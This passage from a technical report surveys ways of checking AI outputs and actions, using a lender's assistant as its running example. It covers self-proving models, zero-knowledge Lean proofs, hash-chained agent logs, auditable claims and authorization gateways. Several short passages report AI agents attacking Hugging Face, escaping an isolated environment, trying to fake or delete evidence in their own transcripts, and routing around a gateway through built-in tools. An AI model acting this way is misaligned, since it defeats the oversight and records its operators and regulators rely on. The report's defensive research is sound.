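Amit and colleagues give two ways to train such a model. In Transcript Learning, the developer collects records of conversations in which an honest prover convinced V, and trains the model to reproduce the prover's side. Honest proofs can be hard to find, so the developer may have to work backwards from the solution. For example, the factors of p − 1 can help certify that a large number p is prime, but factoring p − 1 is hard. It is easier to pick the factors first, say 2, 3 and 7, multiply them to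 get 42, and test whether 43 is prime. Amit and colleagues show that Transcript Learning works under simplifying assumptions that may not hold for real networks, though halving the permitted failure rate can take four times as many transcripts.

The other method, Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback, needs no transcripts. The model answers questions and tries to convince a copy of V that its answers are correct, and training adjusts its weights only when V accepts an attempt. A model that never succeeds would learn nothing this way, so the developer can start with Transcript Learning and switch once the model sometimes succeeds. Amit and colleagues say that AI developers have since widely adopted a version of this method. Even after such training, users have a guarantee that the answers they receive are correct only if someone runs the checker on those answers.

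Amit and colleagues tested their approach by training a transformer to compute greatest common divisors and prove its answers correct. According to PaperNotes' summary of the paper, *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, an annotated version of Transcript Learning reached a Verifiability of 96%.

Transformers can also learn to predict GCDs without proofs. The best models in *Learning the greatest common divisor* (2023) correctly predicted 95 of the first 100 possible GCDs. The models learn one divisor at a time, so their mistakes follow a pattern. A model that had learned to recognise multiples of 3 but not of 7 would probably answer 3 instead of 21 for 1,071 and 462, and would make similar mistakes whenever the GCD was a multiple of 7. A user who saw only the 3 would have no sign that it was wrong, but the checker would reject it whatever evidence came with it.

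Computing a GCD is easy for an ordinary program, so the experiment shows only that a model can learn to prove its answers. The approach would be more useful for problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. Amit and colleagues require the verifier to do less work than an honest prover, since otherwise the verifier could solve the problem itself.

### Checking what a model has learned

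A related line of research checks the result of training. Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff started it in 2021, according to *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024). Suppose the lender hires a contractor to learn a rule that flags emails about missed payments. The contractor, which has far more labelled emails and computing power, returns a rule that is wrong on 12% of emails. The lender can confirm that error rate with a modest sample of its own. It is much harder to tell whether 12% is the lowest error rate such rules can achieve or whether the contractor skimped on the training.

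In PAC verification (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"), the lender questions the contractor and then either rejects or accepts a rule h. Except with a small probability, an accepted rule satisfies

L(h) ≤ L(best) + ε,

where L is the error rate on the whole population and "best" is the best rule in some agreed family. If the best rule is wrong on 10% of emails and ε is one percentage point, the contractor's rule should fail. The protocol is worthwhile if the lender needs less data or computation than it would take to learn the rule itself.

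*Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) distinguishes protocols that work for any distribution of inputs from those that work only for a distribution fixed in advance. The protocols in *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* cover certain families of functions with yes-or-no inputs and outputs, which are far simpler than a language model.

Even a rule that passes may be wrong on 11% of emails, and the lender won't know which ones. The agreed family may also contain no good rules. The guarantee then means only that h is nearly as good as the best rule in a poor family.

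### Proving a theorem without showing the proof

A proof that a program is correct can reveal how the program works, which its owner may want to keep secret. Laufer and colleagues therefore built zkPi, which proves in zero knowledge that someone has a valid Lean proof. The prover writes out the full tree of steps that Lean's kernel would go through to check the proof, and a circuit checks each step. The verifier sees the theorem but not its proof, although zkPi reveals some of the definitions the proof uses.

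zkPi could handle 57.9% of the theorems in Lean's standard library and 14.1% of those in its main mathematical library, given up to four and a half minutes per theorem on an eight-core computer. Some of the others needed more computing power, and some used Lean features that zkPi doesn't support. Laufer and colleagues say that complex safety properties of programs will take more work.

*microLean and macroLean* (Wang, Li et al., 2026), a student project, avoids the missing features by running an existing Lean checker inside a general-purpose proof system. Making a private proof that n + m = m + n took about 16 minutes. Verifying that proof took 276 milliseconds, while Lean can check the original in 2.6 milliseconds, so the method makes sense only for someone who needs the secrecy.

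Hiding the evidence behind a proof also makes mistakes in the checker more dangerous. Wang and colleagues recount that Google used a zero-knowledge proof to show that it had a faster quantum algorithm for breaking a common kind of encryption, without publishing the algorithm. The code that checked the claim had bugs. The security company Trail of Bits used them to make a valid proof that it had an even faster algorithm, which it didn't have. If the method had required publishing the algorithm, anyone could have asked Trail of Bits to produce its own.

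### 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced results from an unreleased model. OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results had a proof in Lean. If each family has one main result, more than 200 main results had no Lean proof.

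OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing 722. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). OpenAI also revised 14 more. Lean's kernel would not have accepted an argument that depended on a wrong sign.

Readers can check a result that has a Lean proof by running the kernel, confirming that the proof adds no assumptions of its own, and comparing the formal theorem with the claim in the manuscript. For the other results, someone has to follow the whole argument. OpenAI had written in February, in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), that the correctness of such research-level proofs is hard to establish without expert review.

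Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the proofs that have no Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts close to his field and thought seven were relevant. Only one of those seven had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Alex Townsend of Cornell thought OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first.

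That might not have meant a long delay. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, OpenAI said its model took 88 hours to find an earlier result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and 17 more to formalise and verify it. But other results may be harder to translate into Lean, especially if they rely on mathematics that nobody has formalised yet.

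Lean proofs also don't establish that a result is new or important. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), by noze, describes ten results that OpenAI published in August, all with formal proofs. Experts who read the results complained to Scientific American that two of the most exciting used ideas from recent papers without properly citing those papers. OpenAI had said that no one had made progress on the problems' main results for at least a decade.

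### The wrong theorem

A proof can also be correct but prove something other than what its readers think. Laufer and colleagues describe the pigeonhole principle, one of their examples, as saying that if n pigeons go into n + 1 holes, some hole must contain two pigeons. That is false, since every pigeon could have its own hole. Their Lean theorem correctly states that if the sum of a list of whole numbers is greater than the list's length, the list must contain a number greater than 1. Each number in the list is the count of pigeons in one hole. The kernel checked only the Lean theorem, so the mistake in the English sentence went unchecked.

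In this case the mistake was in the English and did no harm. A mistake can just as easily be in the formal statement, which makes the proof of little use. *Formal Conjectures*, a page on Reservoir, the index of Lean software, describes a library of unsolved problems written in Lean and includes a request for contributors to fix any that are stated incorrectly. A model that searches for proofs may well find these mistakes first, because a badly stated problem is often much easier to prove.

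### Answers that nobody can check

The lender could use a checker for some parts of its emails. Suppose the assistant tells a customer that she can repay £10,000 over 12 months, at 1% interest a month, by paying £850 a month. A checker can start with £10,000, add 1%, subtract £850, and repeat this 12 times. About £488 would still be owing at the end, so the checker would reject the email. (The right payment is £888.49.) But the lender could also calculate the payment with an ordinary program instead of asking the model.

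If the next sentence says that she can comfortably afford the loan, a checker would need a definition of "comfortably" and facts about her life that the lender may not have. Tone is similarly hard to check. Honesty is even harder, because it depends on whether the model had reason to think that what it wrote was false, and the email doesn't contain that information. Nobody will know for years whether the loan leaves her better off.

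More powerful proof systems wouldn't help much with these, because the lender has no rules that define good advice. Amit and colleagues point out that interactive proofs exist for every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. In principle, a weak verifier could check a claim about which player can force a win in a huge game of Hex, but there the rules define a win.

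When nobody can write a verifier, researchers have tried training a second model to act as one. In the prover–verifier games described in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), the verifier reads a solution and estimates the probability that it is correct. No false proof can fool the paper's ideal verifier. People can prove a bound on a hand-written verifier's soundness error in advance, but nobody has a general way to prove that a trained neural network meets this standard. A trained verifier might catch many bad emails, as a language model grading an audit set does, but like that model, it risks sharing the assistant's blind spots.

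An untrustworthy model may also be able to choose among several answers that would all pass. The theorem about removing duplicates does not specify the order of the new list. A model could write the program to put customers with new babies at the top, so that staff called them first to sell insurance, and the proof would still be valid.

The check also tests only the answer, not how the model got it, so it would have accepted the correct flags that many of OpenAI's agents already had while they attacked Hugging Face.

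Verifying one answer also doesn't show that the next one will be correct. An assistant that has produced 1,000 correct payment figures could put a false one in its next email. If the lender ran the checker on that email, the checker would reject the figure. But it would pass an email that gave a correct figure followed by a false sentence about missed payments.

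## Tamper-evident logs of what AI agents do

The lender's assistant also sends emails, attaches loan statements and, if the lender allows it, refunds fees. A checker can reject a wrong figure before the assistant sends an email, but a regulator who asks a year later what the assistant did has to rely on records.

The last of the lender's six claims was "We recorded every action." Cryptography is very good at showing that nobody has changed the entries in a log, but whether every action has an entry depends mostly on who writes the log.

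### Building the chain

The lender's logging program writes a row for each action. The row contains a sequence number, the action, its arguments (such as the recipient and the amount) and the authority for it, meaning the approval or rule that allowed it. It also contains the previous row's hash. The program then hashes all of this to get the row's own hash:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, n, action, arguments, authority).

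The first row uses a fixed starting value in place of a previous hash. In this example, four characters stand in for each 64-character hash.

| n | Previous hash | Action | Arguments | Authority | Row's hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0000 | Send email | Ms Shah, her loan statement | Approval 501 | a3d1 |
| 2 | a3d1 | Refund fee | Mr Cole, £400 | Approval 502 | 7be0 |
| 3 | 7be0 | Send email | Ms Ortiz, no attachment | Standing rule 4 | c95f |

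Suppose an employee wants to hide the size of Mr Cole's refund and changes £400 to £40 in row 2. Anyone who recalculates that row's hash will get something other than 7be0. The employee can replace 7be0 with the new hash, but row 3 still contains the old one. Updating row 3 changes its hash too, so the employee has to update every later row. Deleting row 2 causes the same mismatch and leaves a gap in the numbering.

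*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) tested a chain like this by tampering with a log of 10,000 events at ten different positions. The chain revealed every swap of two entries, but it missed edits and deletions at one position, the final entry, because no later entry contained its hash. Grouping every 100 entries into a Merkle tree and storing the roots made those changes detectable too.

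### A copy the lender can't rewrite

An employee with access to one row would struggle to correct all the later ones, but the lender could replace the whole log, just as it could replace its chain of training records. Bindschaedler and colleagues' prototype took about 48 microseconds to record an event. At that speed, the lender could rebuild a chain of 1,048,576 rows, with every hash correct, in about 50 seconds.

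To rule this out, the lender deposits the latest hash with an outside party at regular intervals. If it deposited c95f after row 3 and later changed row 2, the new hash of row 3 would not match the deposit. The hash reveals nothing about the customers. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested a second version of the log with its own consistent hashes. It passed every check at all ten positions when there was no outside copy, but failed at all ten when there was one.

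A deposit protects only the rows that existed when the lender made it. A lender that deposits a hash every hour can still rewrite the rows added since the last deposit. One that expects trouble might also skip a deposit deliberately, so someone has to check that deposits arrive on time.

More frequent deposits leave less time for this but cost more. Bindschaedler and colleagues used a public blockchain and estimated the cost from measured usage and assumed fees. With a deposit every 100 events, 100,000 events would cost $6,885 on Ethereum itself but $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. On the cheaper network, covering the lender's million emails would cost about $24. A blockchain is most useful when the parties can't agree on who should hold the hashes. The lender and its regulator probably can, in which case a transparency log or a timestamping service may be simpler, as Bindschaedler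 and colleagues acknowledge.

### Two systems and their overheads

Agent Flight Recorder keeps separate fields for the action the model proposed and the command that actually ran, so an investigator can see whether they differ. Other fields hold the result, any policy check, any human approval, the documents the agent had read, the software versions, and any agent that delegated the task. In a simulated incident, a text search of an ordinary log for safety checks returned 79 entries, only one of which was relevant, while a search of the structured fields returned only the relevant entry.

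Recording an event took a median of 47.6 microseconds and 512 bytes, compared with 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging. The lender's million emails would need about half a gigabyte. Preparing a deposit took about 30 milliseconds, but the system did this only once every 100 events and could do it in the background. These measurements come mainly from synthetic events on one machine. A replay of 38 events from real coding tasks also showed a small overhead.

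*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that runs on a different machine from the agent. The agent sends each proposed action to the gateway, which allows or refuses it and adds the decision to a hash chain. Each decision took at most 0.03 milliseconds, while the model calls took between 1.1 and 12.5 seconds. The decision time presumably excludes network travel to the gateway.

Both systems store the content of each message outside the chain and put only its hash in the chain. If a customer has a right to have her emails deleted, the lender can delete them without breaking the chain. An auditor could still confirm that the assistant sent her something at a certain time, but could no longer read it.

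### Entries that nobody wrote

Neither system can show that the lender logged everything. Bindschaedler and colleagues list completeness as a "non-goal". In *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, Brömme (2026) points out that a compromised logging program could suppress a real message and deposit the hash of a harmless substitute.

The Hugging Face incident shows that agents may interfere with records too. According to Brömme, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research found that agents had tried to fake, edit or delete evidence in the transcripts of their own actions. The agents had limited success faking records of tool use.

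An agent's log usually comes from its harness, the software that runs the model and carries out the actions it chooses. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested whether a hash chain over such a log would reveal false entries. They added a chain to the log of the coding assistant aider, then altered aider to log falsely as it ran. In 14 runs aider left the model's reply out of the log, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

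The researchers had also logged, outside the harness, everything that passed between it and the model. They compared this log with aider's and found all 14 omissions as entries that appeared only in the outside log, and all 14 fabrications as entries that appeared only in aider's.

The chain could not have passed this test, because Aider hashed each false entry as it wrote it, so the hashes always matched. The outside log's perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems, since the researchers knew what was false and used only one harness. They later ran a harder test with three harnesses and another company's model, and set the rules for comparing the logs beforehand. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations, and the check for added or changed text raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. In an earlier test, the comparison flagged 37 of 115 unaltered logs because the exceptions the researchers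 had listed in advance were incomplete. An auditor would therefore have to test the rules on each new log format before relying on them.

Logs can also have gaps even when nobody is dishonest. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one action per turn. If the model requests three at once, SWE-agent rejects the reply, prompts the model again, and logs neither the reply nor the rejection. In the harder test, 19 of 28 SWE-agent logs lacked actions the model had requested. The remaining entries were accurate and in order, so a reader had no reason to suspect a gap.

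Reading a log carefully is a less reliable way to detect alterations than comparing it with a second log. When Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 logs, their most reliable AI reviewer detected 49% of the alterations. Another detected 85% but also wrongly flagged 42% of the unaltered logs. Human reviewers, deciding by majority vote, detected 37%.

Even an outside log can contain a false result if the harness gives the model the same false result. In 14 further runs, the researchers changed any failed software test to a pass before the result reached the model or the log, so both logs contained the false result. Tests failed in 11 of these runs, and in all 11 the researchers detected the change from a separate record of whether each program had finished successfully.

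### What makes a claim auditable

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) uses the 28 runs to support a more general argument about what logs can establish, starting with the claim to be checked. For example, "A person approves every external email" leaves open which emails count, what counts as approval, and whose records would settle a dispute.

Zhao and colleagues call a claim auditable when someone has specified four things:

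- the policy, including its version
- the actions and period that the claim covers
- the records needed to check it, who writes each one, and that the auditor can obtain them
- the rule for reaching a verdict.

The claim "Our agent is safe" does not meet the definition, and an auditor can tell this without opening a log. The definition adapts a practice from accounting, where, before accepting a job, auditors ask whether the criteria are suitable and whether they can get the evidence.

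An auditor can reach one of three verdicts on a claim that every action met a policy. The claim is *contradicted* if the records show that at least one action broke the policy. It is *supported* if there is evidence that the records include every relevant action, and each of those actions complied. Otherwise it is *undecidable*, and the auditor must say which record is missing.

Under this scheme, when a log is lost, the auditor reports a record-keeping failure and leaves the claim undecided. If the auditor could answer only yes or no, they would have to treat the lost log as proof of either guilt or innocence.

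The same approach works for other common claims. To check that "the deployed agent is the one we documented", an auditor compares the versions of the model, tools and controls in the run records with those in force. To check that "our logs are complete and tamper-proof", the auditor needs a hash held by an outsider and a second record to compare with the log. Even then, Zhao and colleagues say, the auditor can't conclude that the log is "tamper-proof", because these checks reveal tampering but don't prevent it.

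### One month of emails

Zhao and colleagues apply the method to an invented firm whose agent summarises documents and emails them. The firm says a person approves every external email. To make this claim auditable, the researchers narrow it to emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026. The policy requires each email to have a grant, which is a permission recorded by the firm's authorisation server. The grant must name the recipient and the attachment's hash, and a signed-in person must approve the grant before the agent sends the email.

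The agent logs what it did, the authorisation server logs the permissions it grants, and the mail gateway, which every external email has to pass through, logs the deliveries. An auditor who compares the three logs finds the following.

| Email | Agent's log | Authorisation server's log | Mail gateway's log | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tx-19 | Names a grant | A user approved that grant for this recipient and attachment at 10:02:11 | Delivered at 10:02:15, with the same recipient and attachment | Met the policy |
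| tx-23 | A confirmation in the agent's chat window, but no grant | No matching grant | Delivered to a press address outside the firm | Broke the policy |
| tx-31 | No grant | Lost for that hour | Can't show whether anyone approved the email | Undecidable |
| Extra email | No entry | No matching grant | Delivered from the agent's account | Undecidable |

The email to the press address has no recorded grant, so it contradicts the claim about March no matter how many other emails had grants. This holds only if the server's log is complete for the period when someone could have issued the grant. If the server had lost its records for those hours, as it did for tx-31, the missing record would not show that no grant was issued.

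The gateway delivered four emails with attachments from the agent's account, but the agent's log listed only three. The log was signed and hash-chained, and it passed verification. The agent may have sent the fourth email by a route that bypassed its log, or the log may have lost the entry. A person might also have used the account, in which case the email falls outside the claim. If the gateway had recorded which program sent each message, investigators could have determined whether the agent sent the fourth.

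Even without tx-23, the auditor would have to match every delivery in March to a grant before the claim was supported. The agent's settings included an approval step, but that wouldn't support the claim either, because settings show only what an agent could do rather than what it did.

Zhao and colleagues made up these records for teaching and haven't tested the method on a real agent. A real auditor would face many more emails and messier logs.

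### Two histories with the same log

Zhao and colleagues also prove that some logs can never support a claim of full compliance. For example, an agent might send emails a and b in March, both with valid grants, and log them. If it also sent email c without a grant and left it out, the log would be the same.

The log contains the same entries in both histories, so the hashes, signatures and outside deposits that the agent's operator calculated from them also match. An auditor who reads only this material has to reach the same verdict in both cases. That verdict has to be "undecidable", because "supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first.

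Stronger cryptography can't change this result, because it would protect the same two entries. The auditor needs evidence that would be different if c had happened, such as the gateway's delivery log. If that log contains c and a complete log of grants contains no grant for it, the two logs together contradict the claim.

The proof assumes that the audited party may leave out actions but never invents any, and that the other writers are accurate and outside its control. In the email example, the audited party is the agent and the team that runs it, while other teams at the lender run the gateway and the authorisation server. This separation may be enough for an internal audit. For the lender's regulator, though, the audited party is the whole company, and the lender could have edited the delivery log because its own IT department keeps it.

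The regulator would therefore want outside records, such as an independent email provider's delivery log or a bank's list of payments. Dai and colleagues did something similar when they retrieved the model provider's copies of 708 model calls and found that all of them matched their outside log.

Customers' emails can also reveal gaps in the log. If a customer has a genuine email from the assistant and the lender can't prove that it is in the log, the lender didn't record every action. Finding every email that a thousand customers received from the assistant in the log would make large gaps unlikely, but an email to somebody else could still be missing.

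### Approving the arguments as well as the action

The user may well have clicked "yes" before the agent sent tx-23, but the only evidence of that approval is a record made by the agent's own interface. A grant on a separate server is better evidence, provided that it covers the details that matter.

Suppose one of the lender's employees approves a £40 refund to Mr Cole. If the grant reads only "issue a refund", the assistant could send him £400 and the log would still show an approval. Including Mr Cole's name and the amount in the grant lets anyone compare it with the payment and see that nobody approved £400. *Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions* (Munoz, 2026) proposes a signed record tied to the exact bytes of the approved request, so changing any detail would produce a mismatch.

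Employees who have to approve hundreds of refund requests a day may stop reading them. Zhao and colleagues suggest letting people approve a batch at once, as long as the grant lists the actions in the batch. The auditor can still check each action against the list.

aiAuthZ ties actions to users in another way. The user's software signs each message with a secret key, and every action the agent proposes has to refer to the user's latest verified message. If a document the agent is reading claims that "the owner has approved this", the claim has no effect on what the gateway allows. But the gateway has a copy of the same secret key, so whoever runs it could have produced the signature. An outsider can't use it to prove that the customer, and not the lender, wrote the message. A public-key signature would avoid this problem.

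### From checking a rule to enforcing it

A gateway can also stop an action that breaks a rule. The lender's rule about email addresses, for example, required each address to belong to the customer whose account the email concerned. If only the gateway has the password for the mail server, the assistant has to give each email to the gateway, which looks up the account and sends the email only if the address matches.

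The email then wouldn't go to the wrong address even if the assistant's model were badly trained, poisoned or tricked by a customer. For this rule, the lender can say that its assistant "never does X, on any input" without proving anything about the model, as long as it shows that the gateway's short program is correct, that the customer file is accurate, and that the assistant has no other way to send email.

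Kodathala tested 15 language models on eight attacks in which somebody without authority tried to get an agent to do something dangerous. Among the models that completed all eight, the share of attacks refused ranged from 38% to 100%. With the gateway in place, none of the dangerous actions went through. The useful finding is that this result didn't depend on the model, since, as Kodathala admits, a policy is expected to block what it forbids.

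The protection can block legitimate work. In a simulated bank, the gateway allowed payments only to known payees. It blocked all seven actions that attackers had tried to cause, but also a legitimate first payment to someone new. When there was no attack, the gateway reduced the share of tasks that two models completed from 100% to 80%. Both models resisted these attacks without the gateway, so in this test it made the agents less useful without preventing any attack that would have succeeded.

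The other risk is that the agent goes around the gateway. When Kodathala left the built-in tools of two agent programs switched on, the model used them for the sensitive action and never contacted the gateway. An operator can scan the settings for such tools, or put the agent on a network whose only exit is the gateway. Kodathala considers it safer still to keep all passwords on the gateway, so an agent that finds another way out has no passwords to log in with. The operator has to test these barriers, since OpenAI's agents broke out of an environment that was supposed to be isolated.

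A gateway that checks one action at a time can also miss harm that builds up over several. For instance, the assistant might send a customer five permitted emails that together pressure her into a loan she doesn't want.

If the assistant can't bypass the gateway, every email has to pass through it, so the gateway's log also solves much of the coverage problem. The regulator would still need a reason to believe that the lender hadn't altered the gateway. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest remote attestation, which could show that the approved gateway software was running, but they haven't built this.

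### Article 12 and the draft standards

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow the automatic recording of events over their lifetime. According to Zhao and colleagues, this requirement applies from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. An amendment in July 2026 set these dates, and some documents still give the old date of August 2026. Annex III includes systems that assess whether people are creditworthy, so the lender's assistant might fall under Article 12 if it helps decide who gets a loan, but not if it only answers questions.

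The article doesn't require hash chains or outside deposits, or specify which records would settle a particular claim. A lender could therefore log events automatically for years and still be unable to show that a person approved every refund. More detailed standards for AI logging were close to publication in September 2026.

Several IETF drafts propose the missing details, though none creates legal duties. AIMS, which an IETF working group has adopted, has the most backing. It requires tamper-evident audit records and states that confirmations in an agent's interface "do not by themselves constitute authorization". But Zhao and colleagues note that its minimum set of fields includes the requested action but not arguments such as the recipient. A log with only those fields couldn't show whether tx-23 went to a lawyer or a journalist.

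*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a standard format for hash-chained logs. For high-risk systems, the agent would have to log the decision to allow an action before doing anything that changes an outside system, such as sending a message. A log written only afterwards can't show that anyone checked the action first. The format also has a field for the component that wrote the entry. If the field is empty, readers should assume that the agent wrote it, so an auditor can at least tell when the only record of an action comes from the agent itself.

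In *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) propose that the user, the agent and any outside service keep separate records, linked by a common identifier. In their example, a user asks her agent for a cheap flight. Her agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and she ends up with a business-class ticket that she can't cancel. With records from each party, an investigator could find the step where the request for a cheap flight was lost. The design can also let each agent store its own records, but Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that this requires more trust in the agent's operator.

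A related draft, *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026), defines a common data format for an agent's messages and actions. A shared format would make logs easier to compare, but the auditor would still need logs from two writers.

### Rules that a log can test

An auditor with the right logs can check who received an email, which file it contained, how much money an AI agent refunded, and whether somebody approved the refund first. The logs record these facts as names, numbers and times, so a program can check them against a rule.

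Other rules depend on what a message means, such as Zhao and colleagues' example, "discloses no identifying information". A program could search for names and account numbers, but a description such as "the dentist on your street who missed two payments" might identify someone without either. A person or a second model could judge the text, with the same risk of mistakes as in grading a test.

Showing that the approver understood what she approved is even harder. The AI Act's Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its limitations and stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much. A log of approvals isn't evidence of either. If the lender also recorded how long each employee spent on the approval page, two seconds for a 12-page agreement would suggest that the employee hadn't read it. Ten minutes would be consistent with careful reading, but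 also with leaving the page open while doing something else.

The log also can't show what the agent intended. Agent Flight Recorder has a field called "intent", but it contains only the action the model proposed. Bindschaedler and colleagues deliberately leave out the model's written reasoning, partly because it varies between models and versions and partly because providers may forbid customers to log it. If the lender did log the reasoning, a hash would prove that the model's explanation was unaltered, but not that it was true.

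## Joining the guarantees in a real audit

The gateway's log can show who received an email and who approved it, but not whether the model that wrote it gives good advice. The auditor's test measured how good one model's advice is, and a proof of inference can show which model wrote an email. To give its regulator a single assurance about the assistant, the lender has to combine the log, the test and the proof.

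### One chain for the assistant

The lender first fixes everything that shapes the assistant's answers: the weights in whole-number form, the hidden instructions, the rule for choosing tokens, the tools, and the documents the assistant can consult. It publishes one commitment to all of these. The auditor then draws 3,000 questions from recent customer emails, and the lender proves what the committed assistant answered. If loan specialists find no failures in the answers, the auditor signs a statement linking the commitment to the result and enters it in a transparency log.

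From then on, the lender attaches a proof to each email or lets the auditor rerun a random sample. If the lender chooses proofs, the gateway can check each one against the approved commitment, check the address, send the email and record what it did. It can also hold back any email without a valid proof. At FlashProve's speed, generating the proof might delay an email by several minutes. Few customers would notice that, though they would notice the same delay in a live chat.

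Scaramuzza and colleagues work through part of such a chain for a bank that must show an auditor that its credit scores come from the approved model. The bank sends the auditor a proof, the key for checking it, a commitment to the model, and the Merkle root of an approved set of inputs. Before issuing a certificate, the auditor still has to find out where the approved inputs came from and whether the proved statement matches what the regulator requires. The bank could also commit to one model and run another. The proofs don't rule this out, so Scaramuzza and colleagues, who call the risk the "deployment integrity gap", recommend adding remote attestation or a signed log of which model the server loaded.

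The credit model in the paper's tests had only 7,800 parameters. Proving one score took about 0.7 seconds, roughly 100,000 times as long as computing it. For an even simpler model, proving only one score in a thousand cut the average time per score about 400-fold, from 594 milliseconds to 1.5, though the paper's text describes the reduction as four orders of magnitude.

### What can slip through

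If the lender commits only to the weights, it can pass the test with neutral instructions and later tell the same model to recommend the five-year loan whenever possible. Every proof will still be valid. Including the instructions in the commitment prevents this. But instructions often have blanks for the date and the customer's name and balance, so the commitment has to cover both the template and the program that fills it in.

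The assistant also looks up fees in the lender's price list. If someone uploads last year's list, the model will accurately copy an outdated fee. The lender could use a Merkle root of the approved documents to prove that each page the assistant read came from one of them. This wouldn't work for the payslips and letters that customers send, because nobody can approve those in advance.

Commercial services don't yet offer such proofs. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the services of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. All four can attach sources to an answer, but the model writes the citations itself, and no cryptographic record links them to the documents.

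A proof of inference also takes the tool results in the model's input as given. During the test, the assistant may have used a simulated loan calculator that always worked. If the real one fails to respond, the assistant might guess the monthly payment. Anthropic and Google already sign parts of a model's reasoning, and Google also signs the model's tool requests. According to Ansari, the provider can use these signatures to detect changes when a customer's software sends the material back, but outsiders can't use them to verify where it came from.

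Sampling settings matter too. If the auditor tested the assistant's most likely answers and the lender later turns up the randomness to make its emails livelier, customers will receive answers the auditor never tested.

The lender might also route simple questions to a smaller model to save money. The proofs for the approved model would still be valid, but a regulator who saw only those proofs wouldn't know how many emails lacked one. The gateway's log provides the total number of emails, if every email passes through the gateway.

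Long conversations may also exceed the proof system's window. FlashProve's window of 1,024 tokens holds about three emails of 300 tokens each, while Sable's would hold about 54. After a dozen emails, a conversation has 3,600 tokens of history, and the assistant may read all of it before replying. The lender could shorten the history to fit FlashProve's window, but then it should also send the customer the reply to the shortened history. Otherwise, the proof will be about a different answer from the one the customer received. The auditor's test has a similar limit, since 3,000 single questions are little evidence of how the assistant behaves in its twelfth reply.

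### Adding up the errors

Let p be the failure rate of the tested assistant, s the share of emails that came from some other model or set-up, and e the chance that a false proof passes. Even if every substituted email is bad, the expected share of bad emails is at most

p + s + e.

The clean test supports a limit of 0.1% on p, so up to about 1,050 of the lender's 1,048,576 emails could be bad. Suppose e is 2⁻⁴⁰ for each email, after allowing for repeated attempts. The chance that even one false proof is accepted across all the emails is then about one in a million. Reducing e from 2⁻⁴⁰ to 2⁻⁸⁰ would not noticeably change the total.

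If the auditor reruns a sample instead, s matters. The table assumes that the auditor can always tell a substitute from the approved model and finds none. Each limit based on a sample has 95% confidence, so where there are two, both hold with at least 90% confidence.

| Check on which model ran | Limit on substituted emails | Limit on the tested model's failures | Bad emails still possible, out of 1,048,576 |
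|---|---|---|---|
| 300 random reruns | 1% | 0.1% | About 11,500 |
| 3,000 random reruns | 0.1% | 0.1% | About 2,100 |
| A proof for every email | Practically zero | 0.1% | About 1,050 |

Going from 300 reruns to 3,000 lowers the limit by more than 9,000 emails. Replacing the 3,000 reruns with a million proofs lowers it by only about 1,000 more. But if 5% of the emails belong to conversations that are too long to prove, the limit in the last row rises to about 53,000, because neither the test nor the proofs constrain what the assistant wrote in those conversations.

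More testing can make the auditor as confident in the test as in the proof. A model that fails 0.1% of the time has only a 2⁻⁴⁰ chance of giving about 27,700 clean answers in a row. But a 0.1% limit would still allow the lender about 1,050 bad emails. The auditor could instead use the extra answers to support a lower limit.

Adding the terms works for ordinary mistakes, but a dishonest lender would look for the check that is easiest to evade. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a state trying to avoid detection will attack the part of the system least likely to catch it, so the whole system's chance of catching it is roughly that part's chance. If the regulator would catch a swapped model 99.9% of the time but a second, unlogged mail server only 10% of the time, the lender will use the second server. They add that a cheat could also spread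 small violations over several parts of the system, which this rule of thumb leaves out.

### After an update

The lender improves its assistant by training it on last month's conversations. The new weights need a new commitment, so the gateway will reject proofs made with them until the auditor approves the new version. In the framework of Scaramuzza and colleagues, even recompiling the same model or changing how it rounds numbers breaks the link to all earlier proofs.

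That is stricter than necessary when the update leaves every answer unchanged. But an auditor can't tell from two commitments how much the answers have changed, so the safe course is to test again with new questions.

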